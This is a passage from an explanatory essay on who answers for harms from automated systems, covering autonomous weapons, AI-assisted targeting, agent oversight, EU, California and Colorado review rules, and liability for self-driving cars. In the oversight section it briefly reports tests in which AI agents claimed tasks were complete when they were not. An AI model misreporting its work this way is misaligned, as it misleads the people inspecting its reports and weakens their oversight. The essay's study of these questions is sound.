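Champagne and Tonkens say that consent must be freely given, but also that accepting blame would be a "nonnegotiable condition" of high office. These conditions are compatible for a president, who chose to run and can later keep the weapon in storage. They are harder to reconcile for a general who took the post years before the weapon existed and would have to resign to avoid accepting blame for it.

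They reply that the blame passes to anyone who forces a person to sign. This is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because the signature is on file and the pressure may have been an unrecorded remark about the next promotion.

The 2023 version helps because it requires a fresh decision each time someone activates a robot. However, it also means that whoever activates the robot signs to accept the blame, instead of the highest-ranking person. Champagne and Tonkens expect the signers to be high-profile people, especially while such robots are rare and expensive, but once robots are common, the signer could be a technician on a night shift.

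Their defence of the blank check depends on rank, because a person of high rank has the power to keep the machine switched off. The clerk who approves 300 account freezes a day has no such power over the lender's software. So even if the blank check is fair to a president, it does not justify the clerk's position.

The proposal may also restrain deployment less than it seems to. Suppose an army asks 20 officers to sign, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is about 88%. The army needs only one signature, and it will probably come from the officer who is most optimistic about the weapon or least worried about punishment. Champagne and Tonkens expect volunteers to become scarcer after a few disasters, which is plausible, but that would be too late for the victims of those disasters. Limiting the choice to one office, as they first proposed,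 avoids most of this problem, but again leaves a general who cannot refuse without resigning.

### Guilt or a debt

The main philosophical objection, which Kiener raised and Champagne and Tonkens quote, is that genuine blame requires fault. Signing a form does not put a commander at fault. A commander who took every reasonable precaution is still not at fault after signing, and a careless one would be at fault even without signing.

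Champagne and Tonkens answer that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do" when no other kind of fault is available. The robot could not have acted unless somebody vouched for it, so whoever vouched for it made the harm possible. But so did the engineers who built it, and making a harm possible is not always wrong.

Champagne and Tonkens give the example of parents who guarantee a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, but nobody thinks they have done anything shameful. It would be better for a commander to make a similar commitment, agreeing to compensate victims or give up the post after an atrocity. Either would be a reason to test the weapon thoroughly. Champagne and Tonkens consider compensation alone and reject it because they think justice requires that somebody be punished, but it is unclear why punishing a blameless person would satisfy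 that requirement.

The military analogies have a similar problem. A captain can train and discipline the crew, and international criminal law generally holds commanders liable for their troops' crimes only if they knew or should have known and failed to act, so the liability is for the commander's own failure. Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, from a law-of-war centre at West Point, says a commander's conduct is judged by the same standards whether or not AI was involved. Accepting blame in advance for whatever the AI does would be much harsher.

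### When a volunteer ends the inquiry

Financiers, software engineers and assembly-line workers may all have helped produce a robot. Champagne and Tonkens count it as an advantage that the blank check picks out one person to hold responsible. But investigators may then lose interest in everyone else. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief, notes that militaries often say responsibility ultimately rests with those in command. It recommends examining the launch of a weapon together with all the decisions that led up to it.

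Reports about the war in Gaza show why those decisions matter. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

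If the officers' account is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants, and checking a target's sex would have caught almost none of the men among them. The officers who approved the strikes would then be close to liability servants, though they would have a moral reason to refuse that a bank clerk does not have. If the military's account is accurate, the analysts had an independent basis for their judgments and can answer for them.

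If a general volunteered to take the blame, that would not settle which account is true. An inquiry would still need to find out who accepted the error rate, who set the pace and what happened to analysts who objected. If the report is right, the people who made those choices are at fault even though they never signed anything.

Lavender also wasn't the kind of weapon the blank check was meant for, because people approved the strikes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) says that armed forces usually adopt AI by teaming humans with machines. Sparrow anticipated this problem and asked whether a pilot who relies on AI to tell friend from foe is responsible when the AI is wrong.

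A commander who volunteers to take the blame does not necessarily relieve anyone else of it, because several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But an institution that can point to a willing culprit has less reason to examine its own conduct, and prosecutors with a signed acceptance of blame have an easy case. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the driver, even though the driver had not volunteered to take the blame.

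### Answering for how an agent was set up

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, keep the idea of answering without fault but attach it to work that a person can do. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Instead, the head, whom they call the principal, writes an "agenda" before the agent starts, setting out the agent's goals, what it may not do, what it should consider and when it must hand a matter back. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

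Inspection can reveal problems that approving each email would miss. Suppose the agent declines meetings requested at short notice. Each refusal looks sensible, but students tend to ask late, so after a week they have lost most of their supervision. The principal can see this in the week's records and add a rule that protects students.

Under what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, the principal owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal could have taken precautions against that type of harm earlier, when writing and revising the agenda.

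| What happened | Who must answer | Is blame appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| The principal prepared and inspected the agent properly, but it still caused harm | The principal | No |
| The principal wrote a poor agenda or skipped inspections | The principal | Yes, unless there is a good excuse |
| The system failed to follow a good agenda | The provider, and possibly the principal too | Only for those at fault |

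This is fairer than the blank check, because the principal has an agenda and inspections to explain and faces blame only for doing these badly. It is also demanding, because a principal whose employer dictates the agenda and allows no time for inspection is still a liability servant. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers' rules limit what a principal can write, and say that organisations must treat the time for inspection as essential. They also cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not, which would mislead anyone who inspected only the agents' own reports. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk system if it cannot support proper inspection.

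They admit that even this form of oversight can become "oversight theatre", with agendas and inspection records that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They say their requirements make the pretence easier to detect but do not prevent it. An agent that handles 40 emails an hour around the clock gets through 6,720 a week, so the principal can only check a sample. A signed inspection record could look the same whether the principal spent two hours looking for patterns or two minutes scrolling.

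## Laws that say what counts as human review

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking whether anyone can do so effectively. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require an official to have the final say, and others require "meaningful" human input.

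Green argues that these policies wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required of them, when the evidence suggests they cannot do so reliably. Worse, the policies look like a safeguard and so legitimise tools that agencies might otherwise have had to reject. An agency that buys a flawed tool and the company that sold it can both answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

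In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, although the formula behind it was a trade secret. The score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to receive written warnings about its limitations. The court accepted the score partly because judges kept their discretion, even though they could not examine how the software produced it.

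Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval through a public process before adopting the tool. Newer laws in the EU, California and Colorado require less, but they define what a reviewer needs and also apply to private companies.

### The EU's duty to appoint a capable overseer

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

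The developer must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, but awareness may not help much, since errors planted in a chatbot's output misled even doctors with AI training.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A company that fails risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face the lower of the two. The duty belongs to the company, not the person it appoints. A lender that gives an untrained clerk 96 seconds per case has probably broken the law, and the clerk's ignorance is evidence against the lender. The Act doesn't specify who pays a customer's damages.

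Neither article generally requires the overseer to look at each case. An employer could appoint a well-trained overseer who watches the system's overall performance and seldom opens a job application. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

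Both articles were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### California's three-part test

California's rules belong to the state's privacy law, and companies must follow them from 1 January 2027. They cover software that makes a significant decision, for example about a job or a loan, without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three conditions a reviewer must meet to count as involved:

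1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Cigna's medical directors had the authority to approve a claim but would have failed the second condition, because they never opened the patient's file. The German loan officers would have failed the third. So the test excludes the most obvious kinds of nominal review.

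But if a company's reviewers pass the test, the rules do not apply to its software at all, so the company does not have to notify people about the software, explain its output or offer an appeal. It is also the first to judge whether its own reviewers pass, and it has an obvious interest in finding that they do. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive.

An earlier draft of the definition also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that some commenters feared the proposed rules would apply to spreadsheets and calculators. The final wording removes that risk, but it also excludes software that strongly steers a reviewer who meets all three conditions.

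### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never came into force, and unlike California's rules it has no minimum company size. It covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An outsider can rarely tell whether a score changed a recruiter's mind, and the recruiter may not know either. The Attorney General therefore adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that set an initial presumption that the score influenced the decision.

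Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption applies if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer then has to show that the score was not a material influence. Its evidence can include proof that the person who decided

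- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct their own review,
- had expertise in the subject, or
- made a decision that did not match the output.

In an example from Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

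The words "before or during" give employers a reason to have recruiters record a decision before seeing the score. A recruiter who does this seems to fall outside the presumption, unless the score leads them to reopen the decision. Mock jurors also judged a radiologist less harshly when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

| | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
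| What the reviewer must understand | The system's limitations and output | How to interpret and use the output | The subject of the decision |
| What they must examine | Not specified for each case | The output and other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output |
| Time | Not mentioned, but may be part of "support" | Not mentioned | The time reasonably necessary |
| Authority | To disregard or reverse the output | To make or change the decision | To conduct their own review |
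| What adequate review achieves | The company meets a duty | The rules no longer apply | The company can rebut the presumption |

None of these tests directly covers what could happen to reviewers who disagree with the AI, such as the discipline that naviHealth's staff allegedly risked. An employer could give its recruiters formal authority to ignore a score and still penalize them for doing so. A long record with no overrides might be a sign of this, which is one reason for a regulator to ask about overrides.

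### Why Colorado cannot enforce its law yet

Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Enforcement is also on hold. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 law, and the US government joined on xAI's side. In April 2026 the state and xAI agreed to temporarily halt enforcement of the 2024 law and any law that replaced it during that legislative session.

The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the Attorney General from investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. This is more generous to companies than delaying enforcement. If the court rules in March 2027, an employer who broke the law in January cannot be penalized for it later, but could be for violations that continue after the 14 days. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file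 its request. If that period began on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December.

Once enforcement begins, only the Attorney General, not a rejected applicant, can sue under the new law. Employers have 60 days to correct a violation. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which the state can seek up to $20,000.

### One vacancy under all three laws

Suppose a company with $50 million in annual revenue has offices in Lyon, San Diego and Denver, and advertises the same job in each. Each office receives 200 applications. Software scores the applicants on their ability to do the job and ranks them. A recruiter who understands the scores looks through the list and spends four hours reading the top 20 applications, or 12 minutes each. She interviews five people and hires the one who ranked third. Nobody opens the other 180 applications.

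Maria ranked second and had an interview. Tom ranked 140th.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| EU, once the Act's duties apply | The company must tell her about the software and explain its role if she asks | The same, and he may have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR |
| California | The rules don't apply, because a human was involved | The rules apply, but he may have no right to a human appeal |
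| Colorado | The company can probably rebut the presumption | The company cannot rebut it, so he gets an explanation and can ask for human review |

Maria's case clearly counts as human review in the two American states, because the recruiter read her application, met her and could have hired her. In Colorado, the company would need to have kept some record of this, such as interview notes, and it helps that the recruiter passed over the two highest-ranked candidates. Because the review was done properly, the company doesn't have to explain the score to Maria. In the EU it would still have to, because having a capable overseer there doesn't remove the company's other duties.

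Tom's case is harder because the recruiter was competent and had full authority but used neither on his application. A company that described its process as "a recruiter reviews the ranked list and makes the final decision" would describe the vacancy accurately but mislead Tom. Human involvement therefore has to be assessed for each rejected person, since one careful recruiter can properly review 20 applicants while reviewing another 180 in name only.

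Article 26 of the EU AI Act does little for Tom, since the company can comply by appointing a trained recruiter with the power to open his job application. His better argument is that the score alone effectively determined his rejection, much as the CJEU found that SCHUFA's credit scores could amount to decisions.

In California, the company has to tell Tom about the software before using it and, if he asks, explain how it produced his score. Normally it would also have to let him opt out of the software or appeal to a person who could overturn the decision. But according to Zweifel-Keegan, the opt-out or appeal requirement doesn't apply to software that a company uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

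### A second look after a rejection

Colorado's law gives Tom more rights. Within 30 days, the company must send him a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. He can ask the company to correct false information about him, but not to correct the score. He can also ask for a "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

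Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* lists the statute's requirements for this second reviewer. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors that produced it. Under the adopted rules, AI also may not assist in the review. The company has 10 days to confirm Tom's request and 45 days to finish the review.

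On paper, this second reviewer is almost the opposite of a liability servant. But the company has probably filled the job by the time the reviewer looks at Tom's application. If it takes the full 30 days to tell him and the full 45 to review his application, he waits almost 11 weeks. A late review is more useful to someone who wants a mortgage, because a bank can approve one more borrower without taking a loan away from another.

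The company also has little reason to read everyone's application at the start. Reading the other 180 for 12 minutes each would take 36 hours and cost $2,160 at $60 an hour. Suppose the company instead accepts that the law applies, and 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, which is the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. Reviewing those nine applications would take less than two hours and cost $108, plus the cost of sending 180 explanations. Most employers would choose the second option. Under Colorado's law, many people would then learn that software had rejected them, but a human would read only a few more applications.

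That could still be a sensible result. If the software ranks applicants well, spending 36 hours on unlikely candidates is a poor use of time, and honest explanations are better than pretending somebody read every file. It works less well if the software has a bias that rejected applicants can't see, because they won't know to ask.

### The objection that agreement proves nothing

Business groups object most strongly to the presumption of influence. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that a person may reach the same conclusion as the software from separate evidence, so agreement does not show that the software influenced the decision. An October draft presumed influence when a decision-maker had reviewed an output and made a decision consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated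 Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber that this penalised accuracy, because a good reviewer and a good tool will usually agree.

This is correct about any single decision. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each independently reject 90% of applicants. They will still agree on 82% of applicants, because they will reject the same 81% and accept the same 1%. If both are good at the job, they might agree on 95%.

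A long run of agreement with the tool is much stronger evidence of copying than a single match. A recruiter who independently agrees with the tool 95% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of matching it on 100 decisions in a row, while one who copies it will match every time. The employer has the records of those decisions and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer.

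In the wording Staney quotes from the adopted rule, the presumption now applies whenever the deployer reviews the score, whether or not the decision matches it. A mismatch counts as evidence in the employer's favour. This removes the feature that Crenshaw criticised but makes the presumption broader. An employer that rejects the candidate the software scored highest now has to rebut the presumption too, although that should be easy.

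Crenshaw also argued that the presumption would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all. That seems wrong in Maria's case, because careful review is what lets the company rebut the presumption. The argument is more plausible in Tom's case, because rebutting the presumption for all 180 applicants whose applications went unread costs about 20 times as much as reviewing the few who ask for a review.

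### Cost, timing and scope

The Chamber complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Technology and banking groups also objected to the short timetable at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The complaint about timing was fair, since employers had about six weeks between when the rules were adopted and when the law takes effect. But the court's April order had already eased the pressure, because it stops the state from penalising early violations.

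CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, pointed out that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. If a company hires in both states, the same recruiter's review may put its software outside one state's rules but not the other's. If the company keeps the evidence Colorado requires and does so for everyone, it will probably also satisfy California's second and third conditions, so the extra work is mostly record-keeping.

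Other changes the Chamber wanted would have weakened the law considerably. It asked Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. But tools of this kind, such as Cigna's PxDx, can make a human reviewer as irrelevant as a complex model can.

Crenshaw also wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. According to Lathrop GPM, it requires more, including that the reviewer consider primary evidence. Without that requirement, a trained manager could confirm Tom's rejection just by looking at his score again.

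By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. In California, consumer and labour groups had objected when the privacy agency narrowed its definition, partly because a company could then avoid the rules by adding a person to the process.

Colorado's statute excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or similar inference. This means employers don't have to treat every search tool as a decision-maker. But a summary that opens with a gap in Tom's employment and omits the reason for it could hurt him as much as a low score. The recruiter might also read the summary instead of the application and so lose her independent basis, yet the presumption would not apply.

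### Whether paperwork is enough

An employer can produce evidence for parts of these tests without changing how anyone works. A training certificate shows that a recruiter learned how to interpret scores, and a job description gives her the authority to ignore them. In California, these documents would largely meet the first and third conditions. In the EU, they would help show that the company appointed a suitable overseer.

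Evidence that somebody analysed a particular application is harder to produce, but only slightly if a ticked box counts. Software could require the recruiter to tick "I independently reviewed this candidate's materials" before the reject button works, and she could do this 200 times in a few minutes.

The recruiter's hours are harder to fake than a ticked box. If she ticked the box for all 200 applicants but worked on the vacancy for only four hours, she spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each, and less if those hours included interviews. A regulator could do the same calculation that exposed the speed of Cigna's refusals. Notes she wrote before the score appeared would be even better evidence, because she could not have copied them from the software.

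Employers could also manufacture overrides. If a decision against the score counts as evidence of independent review, a manager might tell recruiters to reject one highly ranked applicant in 20. Some good applicants would then lose a job just to make the company's reviews look independent. An override is convincing only if the recruiter had a reason for it that somebody else can check.

Even honest evidence can show only that a reviewer was able to judge independently, not that they did. This problem is close to Green's first criticism. The clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested had an independent basis for judgment, expertise and the freedom to reject the AI model's prediction. An employer who could show the same about a recruiter would have a strong rebuttal in Colorado. Yet biased predictions still made those clinicians less accurate, so the output influenced them.

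None of the three laws requires a company to test its reviewers directly by planting errors and measuring how many they catch. Green's proposal comes closer because it would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm.

The burden of proof also matters only if someone demands the evidence, and in Colorado only the Attorney General can. An employer there that believes it can rebut the presumption has no reason to send Tom an explanation. If the employer is wrong, Tom may never learn that a score existed, so he has nothing to report to the Attorney General.

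## Laws that place liability where the control is

Colorado and California define an adequate human review, but a definition does not settle who should pay when the review fails. Two ideas from the economics of law suggest that it often should not be the individual reviewer.

### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay for it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later added that the party must be well placed both to compare these costs and to act on the result.

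The lender's reviewer often fails this test. The developer can check whether the agent treats women differently by running it on 6,000 accounts and comparing the results, which might take an engineer a few days. Having reviewers read those 6,000 files for ten minutes each would cost $60,000 at $60 an hour, and they would probably still miss the bias because it doesn't show in any single file. Botero Arcila argues in *AI Liability in Europe* that liability does not serve its purpose if it falls on a human in the loop who is less able to prevent the harm.

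Even a reviewer who could prevent a harm may be unable to pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People cannot lose more money than they have, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not make them more careful. Let r be the yearly risk of an accident, H the harm it would do, W the liable party's wealth, and c the yearly cost of a precaution that removes the risk. The precaution is worth taking when c < r × H, but a selfish liable party takes it only when

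c < r × (H or W, whichever is smaller).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million harm, and a $3,000 precaution would prevent it.

| Liable party | Wealth | Expected loss without the precaution | Pays $3,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | $100,000 | $100 | No |
| Start-up | $1 million | $1,000 | No |
| Large company | $1 billion | $10,000 | Yes |

Vicarious liability solves part of this problem, because employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes, though not for freelancers' mistakes. Insurance makes sure victims receive money, but it encourages care only if careless people pay higher premiums.

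Some people could easily prevent a harm but could not pay for it, so they pass Calabresi's test and fail Shavell's. Uber's safety driver could have braked with almost no effort, although staying alert for hours is harder. The driver could hardly have compensated a family for a death.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves criminal liability away from people who are not really driving. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits where they could take control of an authorised car while its self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car runs a red light.

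Each authorised self-driving car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) says the government will be able to fine this company or suspend the car's authorisation. Prosecutors will be able to charge a company that misleads regulators about safety. An injured person does not have to sue the user or the company, because a 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay first.

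The Act does not require the user to understand the software. A car can be authorised only if it can drive safely and legally without anybody monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. Uber's test car needed constant watching, so its driver would not have had this immunity.

The immunity also has limits for people who do qualify.

| What happens | Can the user be convicted? |
|---|---|
| The car drives dangerously by itself | No |
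| The car hands over control just before a crash that it caused | No, if the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would |
| The car asks the user to take over, and the time allowed runs out | Yes, for how the car is driven after that |
| The user is drunk | Yes |
| The user sets off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state | Yes, with up to life imprisonment if somebody dies |
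| The user tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to | Yes |

The request to take over is the weak point. A user who has been lawfully ignoring the road must quickly make sense of a situation that the car may be unable to handle. Once the time allowed for the handover runs out, they are liable as a driver, whether or not they have understood the situation. If that time is too short to understand it, the law will make them a liability servant. The government was still collecting evidence on these handovers in early 2026.

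Users who claim the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence is likely to be the car's data, which the company may hold, and the company has an interest in showing that the human was driving.

None of this protects anyone yet. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless taxi trials since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service does not use it. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in September under ordinary private-hire licences. Each car therefore has a driver, whose legal role is much the same as that of the driver in Tempe. The driver must stay ready to intervene and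 is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software drives.

From 7 January 2027, new rules under the Act will also restrict how companies market driver-assistance systems, so that buyers do not mistake them for self-driving ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

A driver's beliefs were central to a 2025 trial in Miami. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

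The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) count heavily against McGee. He admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at that speed. He knew it was his job to stop at signs. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road.

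Tesla, however, had known for months how McGee drove. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. The car detected the SUV and a pedestrian but sounded no alarm. McGee testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla had once said in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

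Whether McGee or Tesla could have prevented the crash more easily depends on the period considered. The parties agreed that McGee was better placed to prevent it in the last five seconds. But in the three months before that, Tesla could have locked him out after his fifth or tenth strikeout.

The Florida jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, who was not a defendant, would owe about $86 million for his share, far more than almost any driver has. If he had borne all the fault, the verdict would have done little for the victims and given Tesla no reason to change its software. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but that the driver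 in that case had been drinking and nobody outside the car was hurt.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering a safety feature without adding three more: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to check that the driver is watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups say these were not standard in 2019, and that the extra braking could have made cars stop suddenly for no reason.

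The point is reasonable for braking but harder to accept for the other two features, because General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017 and Tesla had already stated in its manual where its steering feature was meant to be used. Tesla has a better argument about causation, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

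Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, also wants the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. A British user-in-charge who has to prove that the car was driving could have the same difficulty getting data from the manufacturer.

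In September 2026, Tesla avoided another jury by settling a further suit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements compensate families but do not establish who was at fault.

### Moving liability outside the loop

Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, proposes a similar shift for all AI products in *Humans Outside the Loop*. The title refers to the people who design, train, test and govern a system, not the person present when it produces an output.

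Under her proposed statute, a developer could not count a human supervisor as a safety measure without showing that it had thoroughly designed the system for that person to use. The developer would have to identify likely malfunctions and design the interface, or train users, so that a person could notice the dangerous ones. The lender's agent would fail this test, because no one can notice a statistical bias from a single account.

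Deployers would have to assess a system before using it and would be liable for the risks they knowingly accepted. A deployer that skipped the assessment would be treated as having accepted all the risks. Under the statute, individual users would be liable only for reckless or intentional behaviour, not for negligence. To make claims easier to win, the statute would not require injured people to prove that a better design was possible if they showed that the developer had broken certain statutory duties, such as assessing risks.

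The proposal fits the lender's clerk well, but it fits less well where checking is easy. The lawyer who signed ChatGPT's invented cases without looking them up was careless. A law that excused carelessness would have removed one reason to look, though courts could still discipline lawyers under their own rules. Proposals to shield doctors from liability have the same weakness. The distinction between negligence and recklessness would also matter a great deal, and a driver with 23 strikeouts could be found to be either negligent or reckless.

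Tschider would not exempt small developers from liability, because some start-ups will have closed by the time their products cause harm. But a closed company cannot pay damages, so making it liable helps only if the law also required it to carry insurance.

### Engineers who may not seal other people's plans

The law can forbid people to sign for work they do not really control, instead of excusing them when they do. American states do this for engineers. Plans for a bridge or large building generally need the seal of a licensed professional engineer, who may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law that many states draw on defines that term as direct control and personal supervision.

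The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that checking finished drawings is not enough if the engineer had no part in the design. Florida's rules also require the engineer to be able to answer another qualified engineer's questions about the decisions in enough detail to show that they made or directed them. An engineer reusing plans that someone else sealed must redo the underlying work, including the calculations, and keep evidence of it. By that standard, an engineer who received a complete bridge design from an AI system could not seal it after only reading it through.

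State boards enforce the rule by fining engineers or suspending or revoking their licences. In 1981 two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings showing the change. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans, had left much of the project to a colleague, Daniel Duncan. Missouri revoked both men's licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

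Gillum was not a liability servant, because he was competent to check the connection and could have refused to seal the plans until someone had checked it. The rule is harsh, but it applies to someone who can comply with it.

The seal requirement works less well against engineers who sell their seals cheaply to builders, a practice known as plan stamping. A board usually learns of this only after a complaint or a collapse, because a sealed drawing looks the same however little the engineer did. Most states also exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing, which leaves out most people who design cars or software. The national body that sets licensing exams offered a software engineering exam from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Developers of AI systems therefore have no comparable seal to withhold.

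### Bank executives and reasonable steps

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank in Britain has needed regulators' approval and a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Britain uses this standard because an executive cannot supervise every decision in a bank.

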